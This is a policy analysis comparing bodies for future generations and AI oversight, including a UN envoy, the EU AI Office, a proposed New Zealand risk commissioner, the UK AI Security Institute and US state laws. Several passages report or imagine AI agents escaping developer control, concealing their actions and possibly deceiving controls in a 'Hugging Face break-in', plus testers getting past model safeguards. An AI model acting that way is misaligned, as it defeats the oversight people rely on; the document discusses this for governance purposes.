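The School of International Futures, a British organisation that campaigns for long-term policy, reports in *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* that philanthropists are willing to pay for a UN envoy for future generations. This might get an envoy into office sooner. But governments that would not pay for an envoy might not listen to one, and an envoy who relied on donors would have to show that the donors did not set the envoy's priorities. That would be especially important for AI, because many philanthropists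 made their money in technology.

The United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* argues that the envoy could help push the UN80 reforms beyond short-term fixes. The argument has some merit, since an organisation short of money is likely to cut work whose benefits are far off. But working on the reforms would give the first envoy another large task on top of technology, climate and development.

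Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, sees progress in less visible work. Guterres's office is setting up a network of officials responsible for future generations across UN agencies. Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a group of sympathetic governments, and in July 2026 the president of the General Assembly held a meeting to review progress on the whole Pact. These officials and governments could still get AI onto the agenda, but none of them has that specific task.

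The main follow-up is due in 2028, when governments will review the Declaration at a high-level meeting. The Secretary-General must write a report for the meeting. Four years is a reasonable interval for changes to constitutions or accounting rules, but a long time in AI.

### What the UN has done about AI

Governments put their commitments on AI in the Global Digital Compact, the Pact's other annex. They agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Compact is not legally binding, but in August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution that set out how the panel and the dialogue would work.

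The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country or organisation. The panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publishes a summary report every year. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, although they include American experts.

The dialogue is open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and is meant to help them compare rules and cooperate. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants cannot adopt binding rules or give orders to companies.

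The panel published its preliminary report, which warned of possible catastrophic outcomes, in July 2026, less than six months after its members were appointed. It then prepared a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that it can respond to important events without waiting for its annual report. The panel has more expertise in AI than any of the future-generations institutions described so far, and it has directly addressed loss of control, which the Welsh commissioner's strategy leaves out.

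The panel may give governments evidence relevant to policy, but it may not tell them which policy to choose. The Assembly also restricted both the panel and the dialogue to non-military uses of AI. The panel therefore cannot study the risk that a military AI system misreads a radar signal and helps start a nuclear war, although such a war could kill more people than almost anything the panel can study. Guterres had treated autonomous weapons as a separate matter in 2021, and governments promised in the Pact to keep assessing the military risks of AI.

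### The Stimson Center's proposal to connect them

*Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a 2025 Stimson Center paper by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, points out that nobody had tried to reconcile the Pact's two annexes and suggests two ways to do it.

The first is a Global AI Foresight Network, in which governments, businesses and researchers would continually exchange ideas about how AI might develop. They would scan for early signs of change, write scenarios and use "backcasting", which means choosing a future they want to reach or avoid and working backwards to the decisions that could lead to it. The network would complement the scientific panel, whose job is to summarise existing research.

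This could fill a gap, because the panel's own members have warned that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late to act on, and scenarios allow governments to prepare before it arrives. But Finland's Committee for the Future already does this kind of work, and some ministries did not know what it had recommended. A worldwide network would have the same problem unless governments agreed to respond to its scenarios. Companies would also join voluntarily, so they could withhold their most worrying test results.

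Yusuf and colleagues also propose an Earth Stewardship Initiative. They would turn the Trusteeship Council into a forum that reviews how countries govern things they share, and extend its work from the oceans and atmosphere to AI. The forum's members would consider the long-term consequences of decisions and pass their conclusions to the UN and the G20.

The Trusteeship Council is an odd choice, since Guterres had dropped a similar plan two years earlier for lack of support. Yusuf and colleagues hope UN80 offers a new opportunity, because its reforms are meant to deal with outdated structures. However, the same reforms are part of the reason the envoy is on hold.

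They justify including AI by calling it a global public good, meaning that it is open to everyone and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. This fits AI models that anyone can download better than the leading commercial ones, whose makers can close a customer's account or refuse to serve a whole country. Hale and colleagues' version, in which the good everyone shares is protection from a catastrophe, is more convincing. A forum that started from this idea would have reason to concentrate on safety instead of on every effect of AI.

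### Whether the UN loses anything by the separation

The separation has probably helped the work on AI so far. If governments had placed the scientific panel under the special envoy, it might now be waiting for the same budget decision. Instead, the panel's experts were at work within about 18 months of the summit. Their task is also narrower than an envoy's would be, since it doesn't extend to subjects such as pensions or biodiversity.

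An envoy could nevertheless campaign, which the panel cannot do. The panel's mandate does not allow it to recommend a particular remedy. After the Hugging Face break-in, its members could explain which conditions for loss of control had been present. An envoy could have used their findings to ask each government what it would do if the agents were harder to stop next time, and then reported publicly which governments had no answer. The envoy would have no power to make them reply, but diplomats dislike that kind of attention.

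An envoy could also raise the military uses of AI. The draft functions that Guterres published in 2023 do not exclude them, and governments promised in the Declaration to protect peace and security for future generations. But an envoy might not dare to, because the states with the most advanced military AI include permanent members of the Security Council, and every Secretary-General has to work with them.

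Other people could do some of this without a new post. Guterres's successor speaks for the whole UN and can comment on both subjects. Governments could campaign too, although others would suspect each of protecting its own companies or trying to slow down a rival's. An envoy's main advantage would be working on behalf of future generations full-time.

The Secretary-General's report for 2028 could provide a modest link without an envoy. It could include a chapter based on the scientific panel's findings, with particular attention to harms that later generations could not reverse. Governments plan to review the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, a year before the session in which they will review the Declaration. Unless someone carries the conclusions from one review to the next, diplomats could treat AI and future generations as largely separate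 subjects.

### The EU's strategy on fairness between generations

The EU has moved faster than the UN on future generations. On 4 March 2026 the Commission adopted a strategy as its contribution to the Pact for the Future. Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport, is responsible for it. Tilbury contrasts this with the UN's failure to fill its own post. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Commission has a large permanent staff and did not need 193 governments to agree.

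The strategy has three parts. Under "Fair Policymaking", the Commission promises to use foresight, assess the long-term effects of its proposals and consult the people affected. It also makes the Youth Check, a test of how major proposals would affect young people, part of its standard procedure for preparing laws. The other two parts cover opportunities, such as education, housing and jobs, and differences between thriving and declining regions. The Commission will also finish an index that tracks inequality between generations.

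Most of this concerns people who are alive today. Housing costs and inheritance taxes affect what later generations receive, but the Youth Check assesses effects on today's young people. Hale and colleagues had warned that treating young people and future generations as one group could harm both.

The strategy gives Micallef no authority over AI companies. Its procedures apply when the Commission prepares a policy, so they could affect a new AI law but not the release of a model. Lord Bird's Bill and the posterity impact statement had the same limit.

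### The EU AI Office

Power over AI companies lies with the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024 under a different commissioner. It enforces the parts of the EU AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

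These duties apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. The Office can demand documents, carry out its own tests and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the guardians or committees described so far has comparable power over developers, and neither do most national AI institutes.

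The Office also works on extreme risks, but without referring to people not yet born. Developers that follow a voluntary code for complying with the Act must consider whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, assist major cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale or escape human control.

The Act has gaps, however. It exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. Its main duties apply when a company offers a model in the EU, which makes it harder to deal with a developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use. A commissioner for future generations could draw attention to these gaps, but only a change in the law could close them.

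### What Micallef's office could add

The two parts of the Commission could usefully work together when it proposes new AI legislation. In November 2025, for example, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, which include software that sorts job applications and marks exams. Companies wanted more time to comply. A serious test of fairness between generations would have weighed the benefit to companies against the harm to people applying for their first jobs during the delay. The test might not have changed the proposal, but the Commission would have had to consider the people the delay was most likely to harm.

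That example concerns young people. For people not yet born, the more important contribution would be to study slow changes that no single model causes. The AI Office assesses developers and their models. Over 20 years, European governments could come to depend on two or three AI suppliers that they could no longer replace, even if every model passed its safety tests. Later generations would then have lost control over their own institutions. The strategy promises foresight, which gives Micallef's staff a reason to study this risk, although they would need specialists from the AI Office to do it well.

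Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can already formally alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. Micallef's staff could pass their concerns to these scientists, who would judge whether the technical evidence supported an alert. The Commission has promised a progress report on the strategy in early 2028 and could use it to examine slower dangers, such as European governments' dependence on a few AI companies.

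## New Zealand: a proposed parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks

The UN and the EU assign responsibility for future generations and for AI to different people. Matt Boyd, an independent researcher of catastrophic risk, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago, proposed one New Zealand office to deal with both in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021). Their parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks would be independent, like a guardian for future generations, but would work only on possible global catastrophes. The Welsh commissioner has had to stretch a mandate for sustainable development to cover AI, which the New Zealand commissioner would not need to do. New Zealand has not created the office.

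### The gap in New Zealand's planning

Boyd and Wilson thought New Zealand's experience of earthquakes, volcanoes and floods had narrowed the country's planning. The National Disaster Resilience Strategy of 2019 concentrated on natural hazards and did not mention global catastrophic risks. Officials also kept a register of 42 national risks but, unlike their UK counterparts, published no version of it.

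New Zealand's planners, like the UK's, had prepared for influenza before Covid-19 arrived. They had not considered closing the border and quarantining arrivals, which became New Zealand's most effective measures. Boyd and Wilson think independent experts who challenged the plans might have found this weakness.

The proposal did not rely on departments to solve the problem by themselves, because they were busy with daily work and each thought its own risks were important. Hardly any looked for dangers that the government itself created. Nobody was responsible for comparing an engineered pandemic with a volcanic winter or an AI failure and deciding which deserved money first.

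### What the commissioner would do

The commissioner's central task would be to rank dangers by the harm the country could expect to avoid in an average year. *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025), by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) and the Ministry for the Environment, contains official estimates that show how this might work. The second-to-last row of the table uses Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century, and the last row uses 1%. Both rows assume the catastrophe would kill all 5.3 million New Zealanders.

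| Danger | Chance in a year | Deaths in New Zealand | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder pandemic | 1 in 25 | 15,000–27,000 | 600–1,080 |
| Severe pandemic | 1 in 200 | 375,000–450,000 | 1,875–2,250 |
| Large tsunami | 1 in 500 | 33,000 | 66 |
| AI catastrophe, Ord's estimate | 1 in 950 | 5.3 million | 5,600 |
| AI catastrophe, a tenth of Ord's estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 5.3 million | 530 |

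The severe pandemic ranks far above the tsunami, although a country that planned around the disasters it remembers might worry more about the tsunami. AI ranks first on Ord's estimate but below both pandemics on the lower one, and nobody knows which estimate is more accurate.

The commissioner would then have to ask how much of each harm New Zealand could prevent. Closing the border early could save most of the lives a pandemic would otherwise take. New Zealand can do little to change how likely an AI catastrophe is, so AI would probably drop down the list even if the commissioner accepted Ord's figure.

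Boyd and Wilson proposed that the commissioner's office also look for faults in existing plans, examine irreversible government decisions, and publish uncensored reports looking at least 50 years ahead. It would ask the public how much risk is acceptable, include Māori views of the long term, argue for international cooperation, and send New Zealand experts to research institutes abroad. Boyd and Wilson wanted the office to be "well resourced" but did not suggest a budget or staff size, so it is unclear whether the office could afford AI specialists.

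The commissioner's powers would be much more modest. A law would guarantee the office's mandate and funding and require it to report regularly in public. Boyd and Wilson did not propose letting it block bills or take departments to court, and they accepted that ministers might ignore its advice.

### Why the office would answer to Parliament

Boyd and Wilson compared eight bodies that could do this work. The risk team in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) could reach the prime minister easily, but it worked in secret and a government could use it for political ends. The prime minister's chief science adviser, Peter Gluckman, had started a series of papers on risk, but the series ended when his term finished and the government changed. A ministry for the future would depend on its minister.

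Gluckman and his colleague Anne Bardsley wanted the Auditor-General, who already reports to Parliament, to oversee risk assessment. Boyd and Wilson feared that extreme risks would get lost among that office's other duties. After the storms and floods of early 2023, Gluckman and Bardsley's *Risk listening* called for a new national risk assessment authority, so the main rival to the commissioner proposal now also involved a dedicated body.

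Boyd and Wilson modelled their design on the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, a post created by the Environment Act in 1986. The commissioner is an officer of Parliament, like the Auditor-General. Environment Guide's *Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment* explains that the commissioner reports to Parliament, not to a minister. The commissioner's functions, listed in the office's *Functions and powers*, include reviewing the agencies that manage the country's resources, investigating how well public authorities plan, and reporting on a bill when the House or a committee asks.

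The environment commissioner's post has survived 40 years of changing governments, whereas Israel left its guardian's post empty after a single term. The New Zealand post's survival is good evidence that such an office can last, but weaker evidence that ministers listen to it. Boyd and Wilson remark that ministers sometimes seem to ignore the commissioner's advice.

The environment commissioner, the model for the proposed office, mainly checks other people's work, but Boyd and Wilson's commissioner would also design a national strategy, coordinate departments and oversee what they do about each risk. Like the institute in the British plan, the office would partly judge its own advice. Department heads, who answer to ministers, might also refuse direction from an officer of Parliament. A parliamentary committee would work alongside the commissioner and could at least summon those officials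 to explain themselves.

*Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* (Boyd and Wilson, 2026) describes the office as a "third line of defence", which in the British plan was the role of the independent auditor. It also offers a national Chief Risk Officer as an alternative, but in the British plan that was a separate job inside government. The auditor's role suits an officer of Parliament better. New Zealand would have to choose between the two jobs or create two posts.

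### The long-term insights briefings

New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020 already required the head of every department to publish a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years, without direction from ministers. Each briefing had to look at least ten years ahead, describe trends, risks and opportunities, and analyse possible responses. Ministers had to present the briefings to Parliament, where select committees could examine them.

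Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Current and future generations must flourish*, welcomed the briefings but saw two weaknesses. A department did not have to cover everything it was responsible for, and it could leave out subjects where work was already under way. For example, the health ministry could write about AI that reads X-rays and the business ministry about AI and jobs, and neither would have to mention AI that helps someone design a virus.

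They therefore wanted the commissioner to support the people writing the briefings, collect the results, decide which risks mattered most and press for action. A minister who receives thirty-odd separate reports has no reason to act on one before another. A commissioner who had read them all could tell Parliament which three problems to deal with that year.

New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* (2026), in force since June, instead requires only the head of DPMC to produce a briefing, once every three years. RNZ (2026), the public broadcaster, reported that this would reduce the number of briefings from 34 to one. The head of DPMC must still work independently of ministers and consult the public on a draft, and must also issue guidance to help other departments think about the long term.

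After the change, a single author can compare risks across the whole government, but most of the departmental research that Boyd and Wilson wanted someone to bring together may now never happen. The author also works in the prime minister's department, which Boyd and Wilson had considered too close to politics.

Jonathan Boston, a co-editor of Policy Quarterly (2025), wrote that the change would weaken the public service's attention to long-term interests. Of the 94 people and groups who commented on the bill, 68 opposed it, according to the New Zealand Parliament's committee report (2025). However, RNZ (2025) found that most comments were about the bill's removal of diversity rules. The Clerk of the House, Parliament's most senior official, was one of the few to raise concerns about the briefings.

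### AI in official documents and in the researchers' work

Boyd and Wilson treated AI as a possible catastrophe from the start. Their 2020 paper, *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, called for a dedicated policy team to follow research abroad and work out how New Zealand could best contribute to global solutions. Their proposal for a commissioner lists AI that does not share human goals among the risks most likely to destroy humanity's future.

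*From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) is more specific. It lists the spread of AI as one of 14 pressures on the world's systems and says that it could cause sudden failures in electricity, transport and finance, take decisions out of human hands, or make permanent surveillance possible. The paper suggests keeping people in charge of critical systems, giving those systems "kill switches", and building them from separate parts so that they do not all fail together.

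Officials have written much less about these dangers. The 2025 briefing on hazards lists disruption from AI as a national security threat, but excludes all such threats and focuses on six hazards, including earthquakes, pandemics and solar storms. Its section on AI covers only the technology's use as a tool, for example in detecting small tremors or cries for help under rubble. Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025) criticised the draft briefing in *New government document on hazards* for neglecting catastrophes that AI could cause, but officials kept the same scope.

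DPMC lists 28 risks on the national risk register, which is now public. It puts AI under technological disruption, together with biotechnology and quantum computing, and gives automated cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of AI risks. The entry does not mention loss of control over AI or include a likelihood, scenario or plan, so a reader cannot tell whether officials regard AI as a minor risk or a potentially catastrophic one.

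Publishing the register was still progress, and Boyd and Wilson gave officials credit for it. They had also asked for the hazards briefing to say more about basic needs, public deliberation and the country's strengths, and the final version did. Their request may not have caused these changes, but the episode suggests that two outside researchers with no legal powers can get officials to improve a document. Getting a government to create an office or spend money is harder.

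Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025) surveyed 1,012 New Zealanders for *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, and 60% favoured a commission or agency to monitor extreme risks such as rogue AI, Carbon News reported. Public opinion therefore doesn't seem to be the obstacle, although it is easy to agree with a proposal in a survey, and few people are likely to change their vote over this one. Researchers also questioned the five parties in Parliament before the 2023 election, and Wilson concluded that none was concerned enough, according to Scoop's *Will NZ's Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?*.

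The fuel crisis of 2026 shows why a warning may not be enough. Conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, and New Zealand, which imports its fuel, was badly exposed. Boyd and colleagues had published on this weakness in 2023, and the foreign ministry had modelled this scenario in July 2025. Boyd said afterwards that it was "not a failure of foresight" (Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*). The crisis supports the case for someone whose job is to press for action, but it also raises doubts about the proposal, because a commissioner who could only advise might have added another warning without changing what the government did.

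### A commissioner in a country without frontier developers

Suppose New Zealand has the commissioner, and a US company loses control of a large group of AI agents that break into several cloud computing firms. The firms shut down data centres for three weeks to stop the agents. New Zealand's hospitals, banks and ports lose software they depend on, and ships carrying fuel arrive late.

The commissioner could have done the most useful work a year earlier. The 2026 Act requires every government agency to have plans to continue its critical services through any disruption. The commissioner could have checked whether those plans would work for three weeks or only three days, and told Parliament which agencies could not say. Boyd and Wilson's suggestions include a digital currency that works offline, fuel reserves for farms and transport, and locally made biofuel. These preparations would also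 help after a solar storm or a distant war, so the government could pay for them without first settling how likely an AI disaster is.

The commissioner could also have examined the government's AI strategy of July 2025, which promised businesses a "light touch" (Lensen, 2025, *NZ's new AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*). The commissioner could have asked ministers what they would do if a product businesses had adopted under this policy proved dangerous.

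One existing power directly affects foreign developers. The 2026 Act lets the Public Service Commissioner, who oversees the civil service, forbid agencies to use a particular supplier or product on grounds of national security or the national interest. The commissioner for extreme risks could recommend such a ban on a model whose developer refused to share its safety tests. As with Welsh purchasing, the developer could do without these customers, and the Public Service Commissioner would have to consider the effects on trade before imposing a ban.

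Unlike the Welsh Senedd, New Zealand's Parliament can also legislate on AI. It could require tests for any model that a company offers in the country, but a developer might withdraw from a market of 5.3 million people rather than pay for separate tests. The commissioner would do better to recommend accepting tests that the EU already requires, because companies could then meet the New Zealand rule at little extra cost.

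New Zealand could also influence developers through diplomacy. After the attacks on two Christchurch mosques in 2019, New Zealand and France persuaded large technology companies to make voluntary commitments against terrorist content online. New Zealand has no frontier AI developer, so other governments have less reason to suspect it of protecting its own companies in talks about AI. Ministers would still negotiate, but the commissioner could publish what New Zealand ought to ask for and report on whether ministers had asked for it. Wilson has also suggested sharing a risk agency with Australia, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Govt urged to prep for risks*. A shared agency would allow the two countries to pool scarce AI experts.

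None of this would have let the commissioner inspect the American company, see its private test results, delay its release or order it to stop the agents. The commissioner would probably have learned of the escape from the news, or from an agency whose systems had already failed.

Boyd and Wilson argue that New Zealand should concentrate on catastrophes it is unusually well placed to survive. It is remote, grows plenty of food and can close its borders. These strengths would help if someone used AI to create a pandemic, or if a false warning from an AI system led to a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. They would offer little protection against an AI system that spread through the networks New Zealand shares with the rest of the world, or against a foreign government that used AI to dominate the world.

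## Specialist AI institutes and AI laws as the alternative

Governments that wanted to deal with advanced AI directly have mostly set up technical institutes or passed laws that apply to developers. The UK's AI Security Institute often tests dangerous AI models before the public can use them, whereas New Zealand's proposed commissioner would probably learn about such a model from news reports. Governments have justified both the institutes and the laws by the safety of people alive today.

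### A testing laboratory inside government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), calls it the world's first state-sponsored organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

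The institute's main job is to test new models before and after release. Its researchers check, for instance, whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether users can get round the safeguards meant to prevent this. In December 2025 it published its first report on trends, based on two years of tests. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported the institute's finding that safeguards were improving but that testers could still get past those of every system in some way. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, which several other countries' institutes now use.

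Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, puts the institute's funding at £80 million a year and the world's spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). That is at least £25,000 for every pound spent on the institute. Still, £80 million is nearly ten times what *Future Proof* wanted for its entire risk-management structure. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the government's Budget plans for autumn 2026 included £120 million for the institute, but does not describe this as a yearly sum.

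The institute has attracted strong technical staff even though private companies pay more. One peer told the House of Lords in January 2026 that it had more researchers "than anywhere else in the world" (Parallel Parliament, 2026), presumably meaning other public bodies of this kind. None of the guardians or parliamentary committees could test a frontier model themselves.

### The warning of November 2026

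On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. The MP Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute reported that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. The institute was highly uncertain how far this would go, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the institute also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

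Burnham responded with four principles for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. People should keep control of AI at every level. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check whether developers are managing the risks. Governments should try to get the most benefit from AI while limiting the harm.

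Few advisory bodies get a public answer from a head of government within a day. But Burnham had other concerns besides the letter. He told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that people at the leading AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene.

### Access by permission

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and this has been a problem almost from the start. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed at Bletchley Park to allow this (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

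In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days. By 12 October the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A British law requiring access might not have prevented the delay, because a developer in California would have faced conflicting demands from two governments and would probably have obeyed its own.

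Even with access, the institute cannot stop a release. In June 2026 a member of the Lords said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, some of which might have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had released the model "regardless" and asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

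A ban on releasing any model with a known weakness would block every release, since the institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Somebody therefore has to decide which weaknesses are too serious to allow a release. At present the developer decides, even though it loses money by delaying.

### What the American state laws add

Three US states have passed laws that bind frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

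SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is far below the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, so the law also covers many smaller disasters. The definition includes help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. It mostly excludes a company or government using AI to gain lasting power, because that could happen without such an incident.

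California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it gives them 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which was signed in July 2026. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could check whether a company is keeping its promises, which a published framework cannot show.

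The fines in California and New York are small. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's maximum for a first violation is the same. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million.

The deadlines also apply only to events that count as incidents. SB 53's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Rough notes that the agents took steps to conceal what they were doing, but lawyers could still be disputing the other conditions when the 15-day deadline passed.

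*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. SB 53 would fill two of them and partly fill four others.

| Gap in the UK | What California's SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Partly: it defines catastrophic risk, but developers set their own limits |
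| Legal power to get access to models | Nothing |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Nothing, although Illinois will require audits |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Partly: large developers send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Evidence of safety before release | Partly: developers publish a report on each model |
| Compulsory incident reports | Yes |
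| Power to restrict or stop a model | Nothing |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Nothing specific |
| Liability and redress | Partly: the state can seek fines, but victims get no new right to sue |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes |

California can enforce these duties more easily than Britain could because many of the leading developers are based there. But the law relies heavily on what developers choose to write in their own frameworks, and California has no laboratory like the institute's to check their results. A fixed threshold for training calculations may also miss dangerous models as developers learn to train capable ones with less computing power. Congress could override all three state laws.

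### From safety to security

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its team had always had. He described these as serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament (2025)). The version of his statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) opens with the government's plan for economic growth through AI, which Kyle said depended on reducing the risks.

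"Always" is hard to reconcile with the government's 2023 launch announcement, which listed bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would explore. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, interpreted the change as a turn towards defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, because the UK institute was going to work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. The United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name that June, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Two changes within four months suggest that "safety" had become a political liability, though the evidence of pressure is circumstantial.

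The UK institute still covers extreme risks. Its letter to Burnham was mainly about losing control of AI, and in January 2026 the government told the Lords that the risks the institute helps identify would include routes to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). The institute's narrower subject may be an advantage in dealing with existential risk, since Larks and Myers complained that the duties in Lord Bird's Bill covered almost everything.

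Other people may have lost out. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that using AI to profile prisoners disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and that no single body coordinates AI regulation. Kyle had said that other parts of the department dealt with bias, but the committee still found gaps that leave people without redress.

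Thinking in terms of security also makes it harder to see the existential risk from a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. Officials who look for threats to the state will notice a terrorist using a chatbot sooner than they notice such a government, especially if they work for it.

### Working beside the people who promote AI

In July 2026 the UK government moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public sector adoption of AI. A new AI Taskforce would drive the strategy and "unlock the opportunities" AI offers for growth (UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*). Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce, which is also in the Cabinet Office and leads on public sector adoption (UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*). In September Jade Leung became both the institute's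 vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

The arrangement has practical benefits because it puts the institute close to the prime minister and lets officials who buy AI for hospitals hear from Leung about weaknesses in a product. But the Institute for Government, a research group, called the wider reorganisation a mistake, saying that splitting the old technology department's work between three departments would make coordination harder.

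Ministers who have promised growth from AI may not want to publish findings that could slow it down. HM Treasury's Budget announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), offered help for British AI companies and protection from AI threats in a single package. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, since Burnham published a letter that was very awkward for anyone enthusiastic about AI. But publishing it was his decision, and a later prime minister could keep a similar letter secret.

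An independent guardian could publish its own reports even if ministers objected, as the Welsh commissioner does. But it would need to see the institute's unpublished results to be much use on AI. Companies share some of these in confidence. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe. Security clearance for the guardian's staff, which *Future Proof* proposed for its auditors, would help.

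### Effects beyond the next release

Much of the institute's work responds to new models, and the institute can often say something useful within weeks. The November letter shows that it also thinks about where the technology is going. However, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in April 2026 that its role is "to build an evidence base" for government decisions (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It can tell ministers that a model helps with virology, but, like the EU's AI Office, it is less suited to judging slow changes that no single model causes, such as growing dependence on a few suppliers.

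For each large government contract, a guardian could ask whether a later government could cancel it and still run the service. This requires little knowledge of machine learning, and the Welsh commissioner already advises public bodies on this sort of planning.

The case for a separate public voice is weaker than it was a few years ago, because others have started to speak up. In December 2026 Metreweli called for developers to give independent researchers access to their models before release, including models that anyone can download. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already gone further in September, when their chair wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

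An intelligence chief speaks for national security, however, and MPs have to think of the next election. Neither has much reason to object to a decision that is safe and popular for 20 years but leaves people after that with fewer choices. A guardian for future generations would have reason to object, but ministers might not listen. The day after Metreweli's speech, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went on television and rejected calls for compulsory testing. If the head of MI6 could not change Reynolds's mind, a commissioner for future generations probably could not have either.

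### A stronger legal footing

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to Rough, the government had not introduced such a law by October 2026. It had gained a power to make rules on AI safety, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it.

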